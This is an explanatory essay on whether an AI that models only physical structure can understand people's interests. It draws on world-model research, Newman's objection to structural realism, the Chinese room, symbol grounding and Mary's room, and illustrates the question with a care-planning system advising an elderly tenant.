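# Can an AI That Models Only Structure Understand the Interests of the People It Serves?

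## What the question asks

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems contain a world model, an internal representation of how things are arranged and what causes what, which lets the system predict the effects of its actions. Some of these models cover only physical matters. They have variables for walls, bodies and temperatures, but none for what anybody believes, feels or cares about. Developers want to build world models into robots, smart glasses and household assistants that serve people, and doing that well seems to require some understanding of what is good for them. Whether a system that models only structure could have that understanding is partly an engineering question and partly an old philosophical question about how much of a person an outside description can capture.

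Suppose a local council uses a care-planning system to advise its elderly tenants. One tenant, a 79-year-old woman, lives alone in a damp house with steep stairs. The council has offered her a dry ground-floor flat a mile away, and the system recommends the move, but she keeps refusing. Her reasons change from one call to the next: the flat is too small, the bus is no good, she would have to get rid of things. The system has moisture readings from the walls, a clinic's record of two chest infections and a fall, and floor plans of both homes. Does it understand her interests? Could it come to understand them if its model kept improving but never gained a variable for what she thinks or feels?

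### Three kinds of structural model

"Models only structure" can mean three things, and the answer may differ for each.

An *abstract structure* is a pattern of relations that doesn't specify what is related or what the relations are. In the tenant's case, it might be five unlabelled points joined by arrows. The pattern would fit damp, mould, lungs, stairs and a fall, but it would fit any other five things in the same arrangement equally well.

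A *physical model* adds the labels. It describes physical states and their causes, but has no variables for mental states. It represents the tenant as a body with a weight, a walking speed and inflamed airways. It represents her refusals as sounds on a telephone line, and a good enough model might predict them, but nothing in it represents her reason for refusing.

A *mental-state model* has variables for a person's beliefs, desires and feelings. For a woman considering a move, it might record that she thinks the flat will be noisy, wants to stay near somebody and dreads the packing. It describes these states from outside, much as a doctor's notes describe a pain, and the system that uses it need not feel anything.

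Strictly, the question is about abstract structures and physical models, since only these leave out what people believe, feel and care about. The usual reply is that if a system misses the tenant's reasons, it can be given variables for them, which makes it a mental-state model. That may well be right, but it concedes that a model without such variables lacks something, and it assumes that more description will fill the gap. Critics who think that understanding people requires experience of one's own will reject the assumption and say that the mental-state model fails too. Firm believers in physical models will reject the concession, because they think a detailed enough physical description already contains the facts about the tenant's mind in different terms.

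### World models, physical and mental

The closest thing in current AI to a structure-only system is a *world model*. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, describes it as an internal simulator, with which a system rehearses possible futures before it acts. Given the state of the world at one moment, Sₜ, and an action, Aₜ, the model estimates how probable each possible next state is:

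p(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ)

For the damp house, Sₜ might be the moisture in each wall and the temperature outside, and Aₜ might be six hours of heating. The output is a probability distribution over how wet the walls will be tomorrow. The system can simulate any number of steps by using each predicted state as the next starting point, though errors build up.

Beyond this core, researchers disagree on what "world model" covers. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the concept loosely defined. *World Models* (2026), a broad survey, reports that people use the label for video generators that do not model actions, simulators in medicine and climate science, and language models, the text predictors behind chatbots. Some of the interest in world models comes from people who see limits in language models. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner whose company AMI Labs is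 developing world models, told a meeting in Seoul that it has turned out to be easy to build systems that understand language, but not ones that understand the real world. He wants models that learn physical laws and causal relationships, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026).

As Oh stresses, the standard design separates learning how the world works from deciding what to do, so a developer can keep the world model and swap the goal. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) describes LeCun's architecture, in which the world model predicts the outcome of each candidate action and a separate cost module scores those outcomes. In the tenant's case, dry walls and an absence of falls would score well because somebody at the council wrote the cost function that way. The world model could be superb at forecasting the state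 of her lungs and still contain nothing about whether moving is good for her, because that judgement would be the council's and would sit in the cost module.

Since 2025, surveys have divided world models roughly into physical models and mental-state models. Fung and colleagues at Meta describe a physical world model as covering, among other things, objects and their properties, spatial relations, movement, and the causal relations that follow from physical laws. Their mental world model covers goals and intentions (including preferences and values), emotions, social relations and communication. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) expresses the difference in the notation above. In a physical world model, the state Sₜ is just Eₜ, the physical condition of the environment. A mental world model expands the state to (Eₜ, Mₜ, Oₜ), where Mₜ is an agent's memory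 and Oₜ is what the agent observes, including its own goals and emotions. What happens next then depends on what people remember and notice as well as on physics. Liu and colleagues give the example of a service robot whose user is mistaken about where a cup is. A physical model needs only the cup's actual location, while a mental model also needs the location where the user thinks it is.

Other papers set the boundary elsewhere. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that draws on more than 400 works, divides the field by the laws a model has to respect (physical, digital, social and scientific) and puts beliefs, goals and norms under the social laws. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines a world model narrowly, as a compressed model of how the physical world passes from state to state,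 built with finite computing resources. It also discusses models of small organisations that treat beliefs and incentives as *latent variables*, which a model infers but never observes directly. However, it presents these models as a speculative extension and warns that such variables may rest on contestable theory.

The distinction between physical and mental world models is clearer in definitions than in running systems. Yue, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence*, define a physical world model as one that responds to outside interventions without explicitly modelling the decisions behind them. Yet they also write that a world model encodes the goals of the agents inside it, and that a mental world model may emerge in later generations of physical ones. Training a system to predict video of people favors any internal variable that tracks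 what those people want, whether or not a designer planned for one, so a model intended to be physical can become partly mental.

Sometimes designers impose the restriction by rule. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle what users leave unsaid, includes a simulated "World Model" that tracks the state of devices, such as whether a phone is set to Do Not Disturb. Its designers bar this component from reasoning about what the user intends. But the component is itself a language model, so the restriction applies to its role and is little evidence of what the underlying system has learned. Other proposals leave open whether the restriction applies. Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI", which has a world model at its centre, would act as a guardrail on other systems by forecasting the effects of their actions. *AI and World Models* (2026) points out that Bengio does not specify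 the scope of that world model, which may include human mental and social life.

Language models are poor test cases for a similar reason. They learn by predicting text that people wrote, much of it about what those people believe, resent, miss and hope for. Developers then tune the models on conversations and human feedback so that the output follows human preferences. If a chatbot gave the tenant excellent advice, that would show very little about what structure alone can do, because the chatbot would have been trained on millions of people's accounts of themselves. Its failure would not show much either, since it would have had the same training. Fung and colleagues (2025) point to several studies that found language models limited in reasoning about other people's mental states, even though those models were also trained on such accounts.

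Some AI systems clearly model only structure. The Shanghai team discusses one of them, GraphCast, a weather model that predicts how hundreds of atmospheric variables change over time. Nobody would suspect it of containing a hidden theory of human motives. But these clear cases tend not to involve people. Once a system learns from human behaviour or words, somebody has to check what it has learned, and the strict question becomes one about an idealised system that no laboratory has quite built.

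### Perspectives, preferences and interests

A person's *perspective* is how things seem and matter to them, given where they stand, what they believe and what they care about. The council's floor plan marks the stairs as a hazard, but the tenant may see them as the way up to the only room that still feels like hers. A system *represents* a perspective when it has a model of how things seem and matter to someone. It *has* a perspective only if it is itself a subject to whom things seem and matter in some way. A historian can represent a medieval monk's outlook in great detail without having it. Much of the disagreement over structure-only systems is about whether representing a person's perspective would be enough to understand their interests.

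*Preferences* are what a person would choose or rank higher. The tenant prefers her house, and her refusals are decent evidence of that. *Tacit values* are what people care about and act on but cannot fully state. Her shifting excuses could be a sign of one. Perhaps she would miss being known on her street, and "the flat is too small" is the closest she can come to saying so. *Interests* are what is good for a person, which may differ from what they prefer at the moment. Philosophers disagree about what makes something good for someone.

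Interests do not fit well into the division between physical and mental. Fung and colleagues' list of what a mental world model must capture includes preferences and values but not interests, and it is hard to see where interests would go. Mould harms the tenant's lungs whether or not she knows about it or minds. A physical model can capture that part of her interests without any mental variables, and might do so better than she does. A model's failure to represent her feelings is therefore not enough to show that it cannot understand her interests. It remains open how much of her good depends on her perspective, and whether a model that leaves out her perspective can capture that part in some other way.

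### What "understand" can mean

In *Machine understanding*, a review that joins philosophy, psychology and computer science, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target. They ask anyone who claims that a machine understands something to name both, because understanding a programming language may be a different achievement from understanding a person. The choice of target matters for the care planner because it may understand damp and how damp affects old lungs without understanding why she says no.

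The review sets out two core accounts of what it is to understand something. *Model-based* accounts define understanding by the system's internal properties, such as its representations or algorithms, while *ability-based* accounts define it by what the system can do. Either account can add a requirement about the system's causal history or subjective experience. The review illustrates how the accounts differ with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object has fallen after a given number of seconds.

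LOOK-UP holds a table of measurements: so far after one second, so far after two. EQUATION computes the distance from a formula,

d = 0.5 × g × t²

where t is the time in seconds and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For two seconds it gives 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air friction, so it can be less accurate than the table at the times the table covers. On one and the same test, LOOK-UP gives the correct answer for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%. Which of them has the deeper understanding of falling objects? A scientist who takes test scores to be what understanding consists in will pick LOOK-UP. One who treats scores as indirect evidence, and looks at how each program works, will pick EQUATION, and the two can agree on every fact about the programs while they disagree about this.

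On the model-based account, EQUATION understands because it explicitly represents how distance depends on time, whereas LOOK-UP contains only a list. Chen and colleagues caution that the internal structure must also affect what the system does. Most people would hesitate to say that someone who kept misapplying Newton's law of gravitation understood it, even if a scan showed the law encoded in that person's brain.

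Although LOOK-UP scored higher on the test, 83% to 76%, an ability-based account that counts performance on new cases also favours EQUATION. Given 2.5 seconds, a time missing from the table, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP returns no answer. LOOK-UP's 83% also depended on which times the examiner chose. If all of them had been missing from the table, it would have scored zero.

A care planner could easily be a LOOK-UP. It could store the records of ten thousand past tenants, noting whether each was glad to have moved, and advise new tenants by finding the nearest match. It might score well, since most people who leave damp houses are probably glad they did. It would do worst with tenants who have unusual reasons for staying, for whom the advice matters most.

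High scores can hide a faulty model in real systems too. Chen and colleagues describe a network trained on taxi routes that predicted routes well, even though the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets. A language model trained on legal moves in the board game Othello had a sounder internal model, and researchers who probed its internal states could recover the rules and the state of the board. Results like these are a reason to require both a sound model and good performance, as Freeborn (2026) does in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. On Freeborn's account, a system understands a property of its target when it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, is stably coupled to the target, and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often meet this standard, though they generally fall short of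 the ideal of scientific understanding. By the same standard, a physical model of the damp house could clearly understand the damp. Whether it could understand the tenant's interests depends on whether they are among the regularities it tracks.

Another of the review's examples shows the requirement about history most clearly. An AI therapist has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions. Sessions with a second Alex, similar in the relevant respects, would have left the system in exactly the same internal state, but the therapist has never met her. Anyone who thinks the therapist understands only the first Alex is relying on where its model came from, since the model's contents would be the same for either patient. LOOK-UP partly meets the requirement if its entries are real measurements, because they tie it directly to real falling objects, but this would support only a narrow claim,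 well short of understanding gravity. Some philosophers use the same idea to defend language models, which on this view can refer to strawberries because at least some of the people who wrote their training text had dealings with strawberries. Critics answer that the connection requires a body's own senses and movements, or an intention to communicate, and that language models have neither.

Experience is the most demanding requirement for understanding, and it does not obviously favour either program. The requirement is more compelling when the thing to be understood is a person. On a view that the review treats as plausible, understanding another person's grief requires successfully putting oneself in their place, which requires some experience of what grief is like. Similar intuitions may underlie John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man follows a rule book to answer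 messages in a language he cannot read.

Chen and colleagues then suggest a weaker claim, that experience may cause understanding without being part of it. Even if having loved were the only way to build a good internal model of love, understanding love could still consist in having that model. In that case, a structure-only system that acquired the same model another way would understand love, and whether another way exists would be a question about learning that evidence could help answer. If experience is part of understanding, finding another way to build the model would not be enough.

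Which account to apply depends in part on what the system is for. The review suggests that performance may matter most in a tool, while history and experience plausibly count for more in a therapist, a teacher or a companion. The care planner falls between these cases, because the council bought it as a tool but the tenant, who talks to it every week, may be treating it as company.

The strict question is at least testable on an ability-based account of understanding. The philosopher James Woodward ties understanding to the ability to answer questions about what would happen if things had been different, and such questions are easy to write here. Would the tenant accept the flat if it were on her own street? Would she accept it if her neighbour moved too, and would she be glad a year later? If a physical model answered questions like these correctly for tenants unlike any in its data, there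 would be a strong case that it understood something about their interests. A critic who holds that understanding a person partly consists in experience could accept all these results and still deny that the model understands her.

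## Structure, and what makes a model be about anything

A model can be right or wrong about the tenant only if something in it stands for her. An abstract structure consists of unlabelled points and arrows, none of which seems to stand for her. Almost a century ago, philosophers worked out how serious this problem is in a dispute about physics.

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we can know only the structure of the parts of the world that nobody perceives. He assumed that different perceptions have different causes. Someone who hears a rising scale can therefore infer that the stimuli reaching the ear differ from one another and form a series, but not what they are like in themselves. "It is only structure that we can validly infer," Russell wrote, in a passage quoted by Demopoulos and Friedman in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*.

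The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* calls this the extreme form of a view that many philosophers of science still defend. The milder forms draw on history. Augustin Fresnel found equations for light that worked, although he believed light was a vibration in an all-pervading ether. Later physicists dropped the ether and kept the equations, so one might say that Fresnel was right about the structure of light but wrong about its nature.

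### Four people and four bricks

The mathematician Max Newman objected to Russell within a year, in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). He began by making the notion of structure exact. Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that two members of one system are related exactly when their partners in the other are. Newman's example was a group of people mapped as dots on paper, with a line joining two dots if the people they represent know each other.

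Take four people. Ann knows Bill, Bill knows Cath, Cath knows Dev, and no other pair has met:

Ann – Bill – Cath – Dev

Four bricks are lying around a yard, none of them touching. We can pair Ann with brick 1, Bill with brick 2, and so on, and define a relation, "linked", that holds between bricks 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4, and between no others. The bricks now form a chain as well. In logic a relation is just a set of pairs, so these three pairs are a relation even if nothing seems to really link the bricks.

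The recipe works for any structure and any collection with enough members. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, gives the general proof, which for a two-place relation R comes down to one line. If f pairs each member of the first collection with a member of the second, the copied relation is

R′ = {(f(x), f(y)) : (x, y) is in R}

The four people also show how much information is lost when the relation is left unspecified. They make six pairs, and each pair either has met or has not, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns of acquaintance. Four people can be ordered in 24 ways, but each chain reads the same backwards, so only 12 of the patterns are chains. The statement "acquaintance puts these four people in a chain" therefore rules out 52 patterns, while "some relation or other puts these four people in a chain" rules out none, because it requires only that there are four people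 and would be true even if they were all strangers.

Newman objected that Russell's view allowed him to say only that "some relation or other" holds between things in the unperceived world. If Russell had known which relation it was, he would have known something about the world besides its structure. Newman concluded that, on Russell's view, nobody can discover anything about the unperceived world except how many things it contains. Russell wrote to Newman that his own claims were indeed "either false or trivial" and that he was "somewhat ashamed" at not having noticed. Scholars dispute how much he meant to concede. Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, thinks the letter is missing a crucial "not". Pashby (2015), in *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman*, argues that Russell could already avoid the objection because he held that people perceive some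 relations directly.

Lutz (2017) argues in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* that the objection can be read in two ways. If our knowledge has the form "there are some relations arranged like this", with every non-logical term replaced by "some", it reduces to a claim about how many things there are. But Russell may have meant that we know the pattern of the relations that actually hold, without knowing what the related things are. That would be like learning that one particular, unnamed relation puts the four people in a chain. This would rule out that the relation forms a ring, so the knowledge is far from trivial. Lutz says that on this reading, Newman's objection merely expresses what structural realists believe.

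Votsis defends a similar position. Anyone can work out that 133 plus 123 is 256 without observing anything, but a person who counts two piles of stones and gets 256 has learned something about the stones. Similarly, a structure found by investigation is informative, even though set theory guarantees that a structure of that shape exists. Votsis grants that the structure does not single out which things or relations have it, but thinks no one can hope to learn more than the structure.

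Physicists might be able to accept that, but a care planner could not. A chain found by interviewing four people also fits four bricks, so a system that stored only the pattern could not tell whether a break in the chain meant that a friendship had ended or that somebody had moved a brick.

### What the replies add

Newman anticipated the obvious objection that the relation between the bricks is contrived, and called a relation "fictitious" if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. Excluding fictitious relations does not help much, because real ones are easy to find. If someone paints the numbers 1 to 4 on the bricks, "painted with consecutive numbers" is a real relation that puts them in a chain. To exclude it, we would have to say that acquaintance is an important relation and consecutive painting a trivial one, and Newman thought it absurd to count importance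 among the basic, unanalysable qualities of the world. Rudolf Carnap did something similar in 1928, when he proposed treating "founded" relations, which people can experience as natural, as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman side with Newman.

David Lewis later argued that some relations simply are more natural than others, and that only these count when we ask whether a theory is true. Frigg and Votsis (2011) report two difficulties. Opinions about what is natural may change radically over the history of science, and it is doubtful that anyone can pick out the natural relations without knowing more than structure.

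Another proposal, by Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi, adds phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to the language of the theory. An arbitrary list of pairs of bricks obeys no law, so it no longer qualifies. Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, asks how a pure structuralist could know which of these phrases to apply. Most plausibly, she relies on what the theory says about the hidden things themselves, which she can't do as a pure structuralist. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that the proposal works only if relations are restricted in a way that Melia and Saatsi had rejected. These are good reasons to stop calling the result pure structuralism, but not to leave causes and laws out of a model.

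The other main strategy is to anchor some terms in observation. Philosophers do this with a *Ramsey sentence*, which keeps a theory's observational terms and replaces every other term with "some property". A standard example starts from the claim that if a radium atom decays, a suitably placed Geiger counter clicks. Its Ramsey sentence is

∃X₁ ∃X₂ ∀x ((X₁x ∧ X₂x) → ∃y Qy)

or in words: there are two properties such that, if anything has both, there is a click (Q) in the counter. The click keeps its ordinary meaning, while radium and decay have gone.

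This is an improvement because the sentence now makes predictions that could fail, but it adds very little beyond them. Ketland (2013), in *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism*, explains that the Ramsey sentence is true exactly when the theory has a model that gets the observable facts right and contains the right number of unobservable things. Someone who believes it therefore believes hardly more than someone who trusts the theory's predictions and has no opinion about atoms. Pierre Cruse suggested also keeping relations that people can observe in some cases and extend to others, such as "larger than", which applies to molecules as well as bricks. According to Frigg and Votsis, Peter Ainsworth then proved a similar theorem for this version. The theory now specifies which observable relations the unobservable things stand in, but still nothing about their unobservable relations.

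The Ramsey result applies to systems that learn latent variables. Suppose the care planner is connected to moisture sensors and a telephone log, and training produces an unlabelled internal quantity that helps it predict the tenant's refusals. If the only evidence is that some hidden quantity fits the log, then claiming that such a quantity exists adds little to the predictions. We would need further evidence to call the quantity "attachment to her street", for example that it changes when her neighbour moves away but not when the bus timetable changes.

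Newman himself suggested that Russell could say we know the world's structure with respect to one relation whose meaning we grasp directly, something like causal nearness. But he warned that this repair breaches the principle that we know only structure, since anyone who admits one piece of non-structural knowledge can be asked why there should not be more. He was right, and the same objection applies to the other repairs, which work only when they add natural kinds, laws, causes or observations. A model with these additions is no longer an abstract structure. If it has sensors in the tenant's walls and variables for what makes them damp, it is a physical model.

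### Intentionality and the Chinese room

Labels and causes help only if the labels stand for something. Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. Franz Brentano, who brought the notion into modern philosophy in 1874, held that every mental state, such as a fear or a belief, is directed at something and that nothing merely physical is. Maps and thermometers are physical and seem to be about things, but many philosophers answer that this is only because people make and read them. Likewise, the care planner's variable "tenant" might be about the tenant only because the council's staff interpret it that way.

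Hilary Putnam's *model-theoretic argument* extends Newman's worry from relations to what words refer to. As Demopoulos and Friedman present it, the argument starts with a consistent theory whose observable predictions are all true. Because the theory is consistent, there must be some abstract collection of objects of which its sentences are true. If this collection has as many members as the world does, we can pair each member with a thing in the world and let each theoretical term apply to the partners of whatever it applied to in the collection. The theory is then true of the world, however mistaken it was as its inventors meant it. So unless something rules out this arbitrary way of assigning referents, a consistent theory that makes the right predictions cannot be false.

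The trick is easier to see in a toy version with no observational anchors, where we swap the tenant with her kettle. "The tenant" now refers to the kettle, and "coughs" applies to anything whose swap-partner coughs. The kettle's partner is the tenant, who coughs, so "the tenant coughs" is still true. If we reinterpret every other word in the same way, every true sentence stays true.

Most people want to reply that "the tenant" refers to the woman because she, not the kettle, caused people to use the phrase. Putnam answered that a theory of causes is only more words, which somebody can reinterpret like the rest. Lewis replied that the causal connection itself fixes the reference, whether or not anyone has a theory of it. Lewis's argument seems stronger, because the damp in a wall causes a moisture sensor's reading, and no reinterpretation of the manual will make that reading depend on the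 kettle.

John Searle's *Chinese room* thought experiment, from 1980, concerns understanding more than reference. A man in a room matches the shapes of Chinese characters against a rule book and copies out the shapes it prescribes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running a program likewise has only rules for handling symbols by their shape, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. His key premise is that syntax (the form of symbols) is not enough for semantics (what they mean).

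According to the *systems reply*, the whole system of man, book and paper understands Chinese, and the man is only a part of it. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors, so that he was the whole system, and still not understand a word. Defenders of the reply say that the man's head would then contain two systems, one of which understands Chinese. People's intuitions differ sharply on whether that is believable, and in his example Searle assumes an answer more than he argues for one.

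The *robot reply* matters more for a system wired to a house. It holds that a program in a box may not understand, but a computer in a robot with cameras and arms could. Searle replied that the camera's signals would just be more shapes for the man in the room to look up. He also remarked that adding causal relations with the outside world concedes that understanding is not just a matter of manipulating symbols. That concession undermines the case for understanding in a purely formal system, but not in a physical model, which isn't purely formal.

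Stevan Harnad recast the difficulty in 1990 as the *symbol grounding problem*. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) recounts his comparison with a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Somebody who knows no Chinese looks up a word, finds it defined by other Chinese words, looks those up too, and only ever finds more Chinese words. Harnad proposed tying some symbols to a system's ability to pick out things by their sensory effects, and building the other symbols from those.

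### Do language models refer?

Text-only language models are the obvious candidates for Harnad's dictionary, and philosophers have spent much of 2025 and 2026 arguing about whether the models' words refer to anything. There are four main answers to what could tie words to things, and the philosophers mostly disagree about which of these ties are needed.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a language model misses what the people who wrote its training text meant, because it receives only the text's form. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) explains that, in their view, form is whatever can be observed of language, such as marks or bytes, while meaning relates that form to something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.

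A second answer is causal history. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen discuss a speaker called Lucy, who picked up the name "Peano" from other people and whose only belief about Peano is false. She still refers to him, because her use of the name goes back to people who did. If that is enough for Lucy, it may be enough for a language model. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that a speaker who borrows a name must intend to use it as the others do. Saul Kripke, who did much to develop the causal account of names, also required this intention. The argument then depends on whether a language model has intentions, which is hardly easier to settle than whether it refers. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* raises a different worry, that reference seems too thin if it is only a historical link from an output back to an object.

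Other philosophers locate meaning in use, or in the relations between words. Distributional semantics derives a word's meaning from its relationship with other words, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this suits language models, since they process words in that form. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) holds that the structure and frequency of a word's relations to other words determine its meaning. *LLMs grasp morality in concept* (Pock, Ye and Moore, 2023) goes further and treats all meaning as relations between experiences, so that the concept of fairness is everything it signifies and everything that signifies it. The paper concludes that language models already grasp morality "in concept".

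This has some appeal for a word like "fairness", because there is no object to point at. But Newman's theorem applies to any theory on which relations alone determine what a word refers to, since something else could have the same relations. Pock and colleagues accept that reference is always underdetermined, and think communication still succeeds when the relations in two speakers' experiences correspond. That may be enough for discussing fairness in general, but it is much less convincing for advice to a particular woman. A network of relations that fits her would equally fit another tenant in a similar position, like the second Alex whom the AI therapist never met.

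The last answer is sensorimotor contact, an updated version of the robot reply. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) takes it as obvious that text-based models lack reference, and suggests that models also trained on images and other sensory data could ground their words outside text. But *What General Intelligence Requires* judges that multimodal training had not closed the gap by early 2026. A camera seems to supply a connection to physical things, so the disagreement must be about what else a system has to do with that connection. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) holds that language models get around the grounding problem rather than solve it.

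Experiments on the insides of models provide only limited evidence of what those models are about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that the internal states of Llama-2, a family of language models, encode where places are and when events happened in a form that a simple linear calculation can read off. Newman's theorem is a reason for caution, since a flexible enough decoder could find a map of Europe in almost any system with enough distinct states. A linear decoder is much less flexible, so the result is still some evidence. But information that a researcher can decode may play no part in what the model does.

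### What an anchored model is about

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière propose two conditions for reference that apply to sensors as easily as to words. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* reports that, on their account, a system's internal state refers to something if it stands in the right causal and informational relations to that thing, and if the system's history of selection gave the state the function of carrying that information. The care planner's moisture variable meets both conditions, because the sensor responds to damp in the wall and training kept the variable because it tracked the damp. So does a variable for the tenant's walking speed, if its data came from her. Newman's objection, though devastating for a system that has only abstract structure, therefore does not by itself count against a physical model that is causally connected to what it represents.

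*A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that the objection applies to every causal theory of perception, including non-structuralist ones. If so, being at one end of a causal chain may not be enough for perceiving or judging anything about what lies at the other. This is a serious problem for explaining how a perceiver grasps the world. It is less serious for the claim that a variable carries information about a wall, which can be true even if the system grasps nothing.

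Anchoring the care planner to the tenant does not settle which facts about her it represents. Philosophers have long argued over whether the brain state that makes a frog snap at flies represents flies, food, or small dark moving things. The frog's evolutionary history fits all three. A variable that training kept because it predicted the tenant's refusals raises the same question. It is connected to her and carries information, but it might represent the sounds she makes on the telephone, a pattern in her behaviour, or her wish to stay where people know her.

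## Felt experience and third-person description

A variable could represent the tenant's wish to stay and still leave out how it feels to have that wish. Pain is a clearer example. Suppose her hip has ached since the fall. A complete physical model would include the damaged tissue, the nerve signals, the limp and the calls to the doctor's surgery. Many philosophers think it would still omit the ache's *phenomenal character*, or what the ache is like for her.

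Four arguments for that view have dominated the debate since the 1970s. They are mostly arguments against *physicalism*, the doctrine that everything is physical. A care planner raises the narrower question of what someone could work out from a complete physical description. Some replies that successfully defend physicalism therefore don't help the care planner.

### The bat, Mary and the gap

In *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), Thomas Nagel assumes that there is something it is like to be a bat, an animal that finds its way by listening to the echoes of its own cries. He argues that every such experience belongs essentially to a single point of view, while a physical theory becomes objective by leaving particular points of view behind. We can explain lightning this way because we can treat how it looks as an effect on human observers and set that aside, but we can't set aside how things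 seem when that is what we are trying to explain.

Nagel's conclusion is milder than its reputation suggests. He thought physicalism might be true in some way that nobody yet understands. In a later reply to a critic, he denied ever claiming that we can know nothing about what it is like to be a bat. He had proposed an "objective phenomenology" that would describe experiences partly in terms understandable to beings who cannot have them, and he counted later discoveries about bats as results of that kind.

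Frank Jackson replaced the bat with a scientist. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned everything physical science can teach about colour vision. One day she walks out and sees something red. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, sets out the argument in this way:

1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows all the physical facts.
2. Before she leaves the room, she does not know all the facts, because she does not know what it is like to see red.
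3. So the physical facts are not all the facts.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* explains that Mary knows completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, as well as causes and relations. She is in effect a perfected version of the care planner's physical model. In *What Mary Didn't Know*, Jackson (1986) stressed that she also learns about other people. When she sees a ripe tomato, she realises how thin her idea of everybody else's mental life has been. Jackson later retracted the argument, though other philosophers still defend it.

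Joseph Levine argued in 1983 that there is an *explanatory gap* between physical processes and felt experience. Scientists can explain heat by showing that moving molecules do everything that heat does, such as boiling water and melting wax. After that, it makes little sense to ask why the motion is heat. If scientists discovered that pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres, they could explain how the firing makes people wince and avoid hot stoves, but not why it feels the way it does, or feels like anything at all. Levine's claim was about explanation, and he allowed that pain might simply be the firing.

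David Chalmers gives a general reason to expect such a gap, and his argument bears most directly on systems that model only structure:

1. Physical descriptions characterise the world in terms of structure and dynamics, meaning how things are arranged and how the arrangement changes.
2. Whatever one can deduce from facts of this kind is itself a fact about structure and dynamics.
3. Truths about what experience is like are not truths about structure and dynamics.
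4. So nobody can deduce what experience is like from a physical description.

This "structure" is richer than the abstract structure that Newman's four bricks shared with four acquaintances, because it includes space, time and causes. It also includes mass and charge, since Chalmers points out that physics defines them by the roles they play. Chemistry follows from physics and biology from chemistry, and both describe further arrangement and behaviour. A future physics would presumably add new structures, so waiting for one does not help.

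Daniel Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers have raised a technical objection to the premise about what one can deduce. Chalmers counts truths about space as structural, but he also defines spatial terms by their role in causing spatial experiences, so a statement about where the stairs are would already imply something about experience. Roelofs answers in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space* that a small, well-motivated change to the premise removes the problem.

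### Replies that would help a physical model, and one that would not

Many physicalists accept that Mary learns something when she leaves the room, but deny that it is a new fact. Brian Loar and others hold that she acquires a *phenomenal concept*, a way of thinking about an experience by recognising it from the inside. She uses it to think about a brain state she already knew under its scientific description. Similarly, people once knew a lot about water without knowing that it was H₂O, though the two are the same substance. Chalmers objects that someone with all the physical facts could deduce that water is H₂O, but Mary could not deduce that a certain brain state is the experience of red.

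The care planner gains nothing from that exchange, whoever wins it. Loar denies that we can infer what the world contains from what Mary cannot deduce. He does not dispute that she could not work out what red is like, and a planner with only a physical model of the tenant would likewise be unable to work out what the tenant's experience is like.

David Lewis's *ability hypothesis* denies that Mary was missing any facts. On this view, knowing what it is like to see red is know-how, like knowing how to swim. When Mary leaves the room, she gains the abilities to recognise, remember and imagine red. An obvious objection is that she also seems to find something out, since she might have guessed beforehand how red looks to other people, and her guess could have been wrong. If Lewis is right, though, a physical model could contain every fact about the tenant's ache while the system using it was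 unable to imagine the ache. That inability would matter only if the system had to imagine pain to do its job.

*Illusionists* reject the assumption that experience has a phenomenal character for science to leave out. They hold that brains represent themselves as having private, indescribable qualities, and that the task is to explain why. Daniel Dennett argued similarly that if Mary really knew everything physical, red would not surprise her, and that we think otherwise only because we cannot conceive of knowing that much. The encyclopedia entry *Knowledge Argument* gives the standard answer, that we need only understand what kind of knowledge Mary has. Chalmers adds that illusionists seem to deny the obvious, and that their arguments tend to assume from the start that only behaviour and reports need explaining. He also admits that the dispute usually comes down to intuition. An illusionist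 can still accept that the tenant's hip puts her in a state that she hates and that keeps her awake. On this view, a good enough physical model could represent everything about that state.

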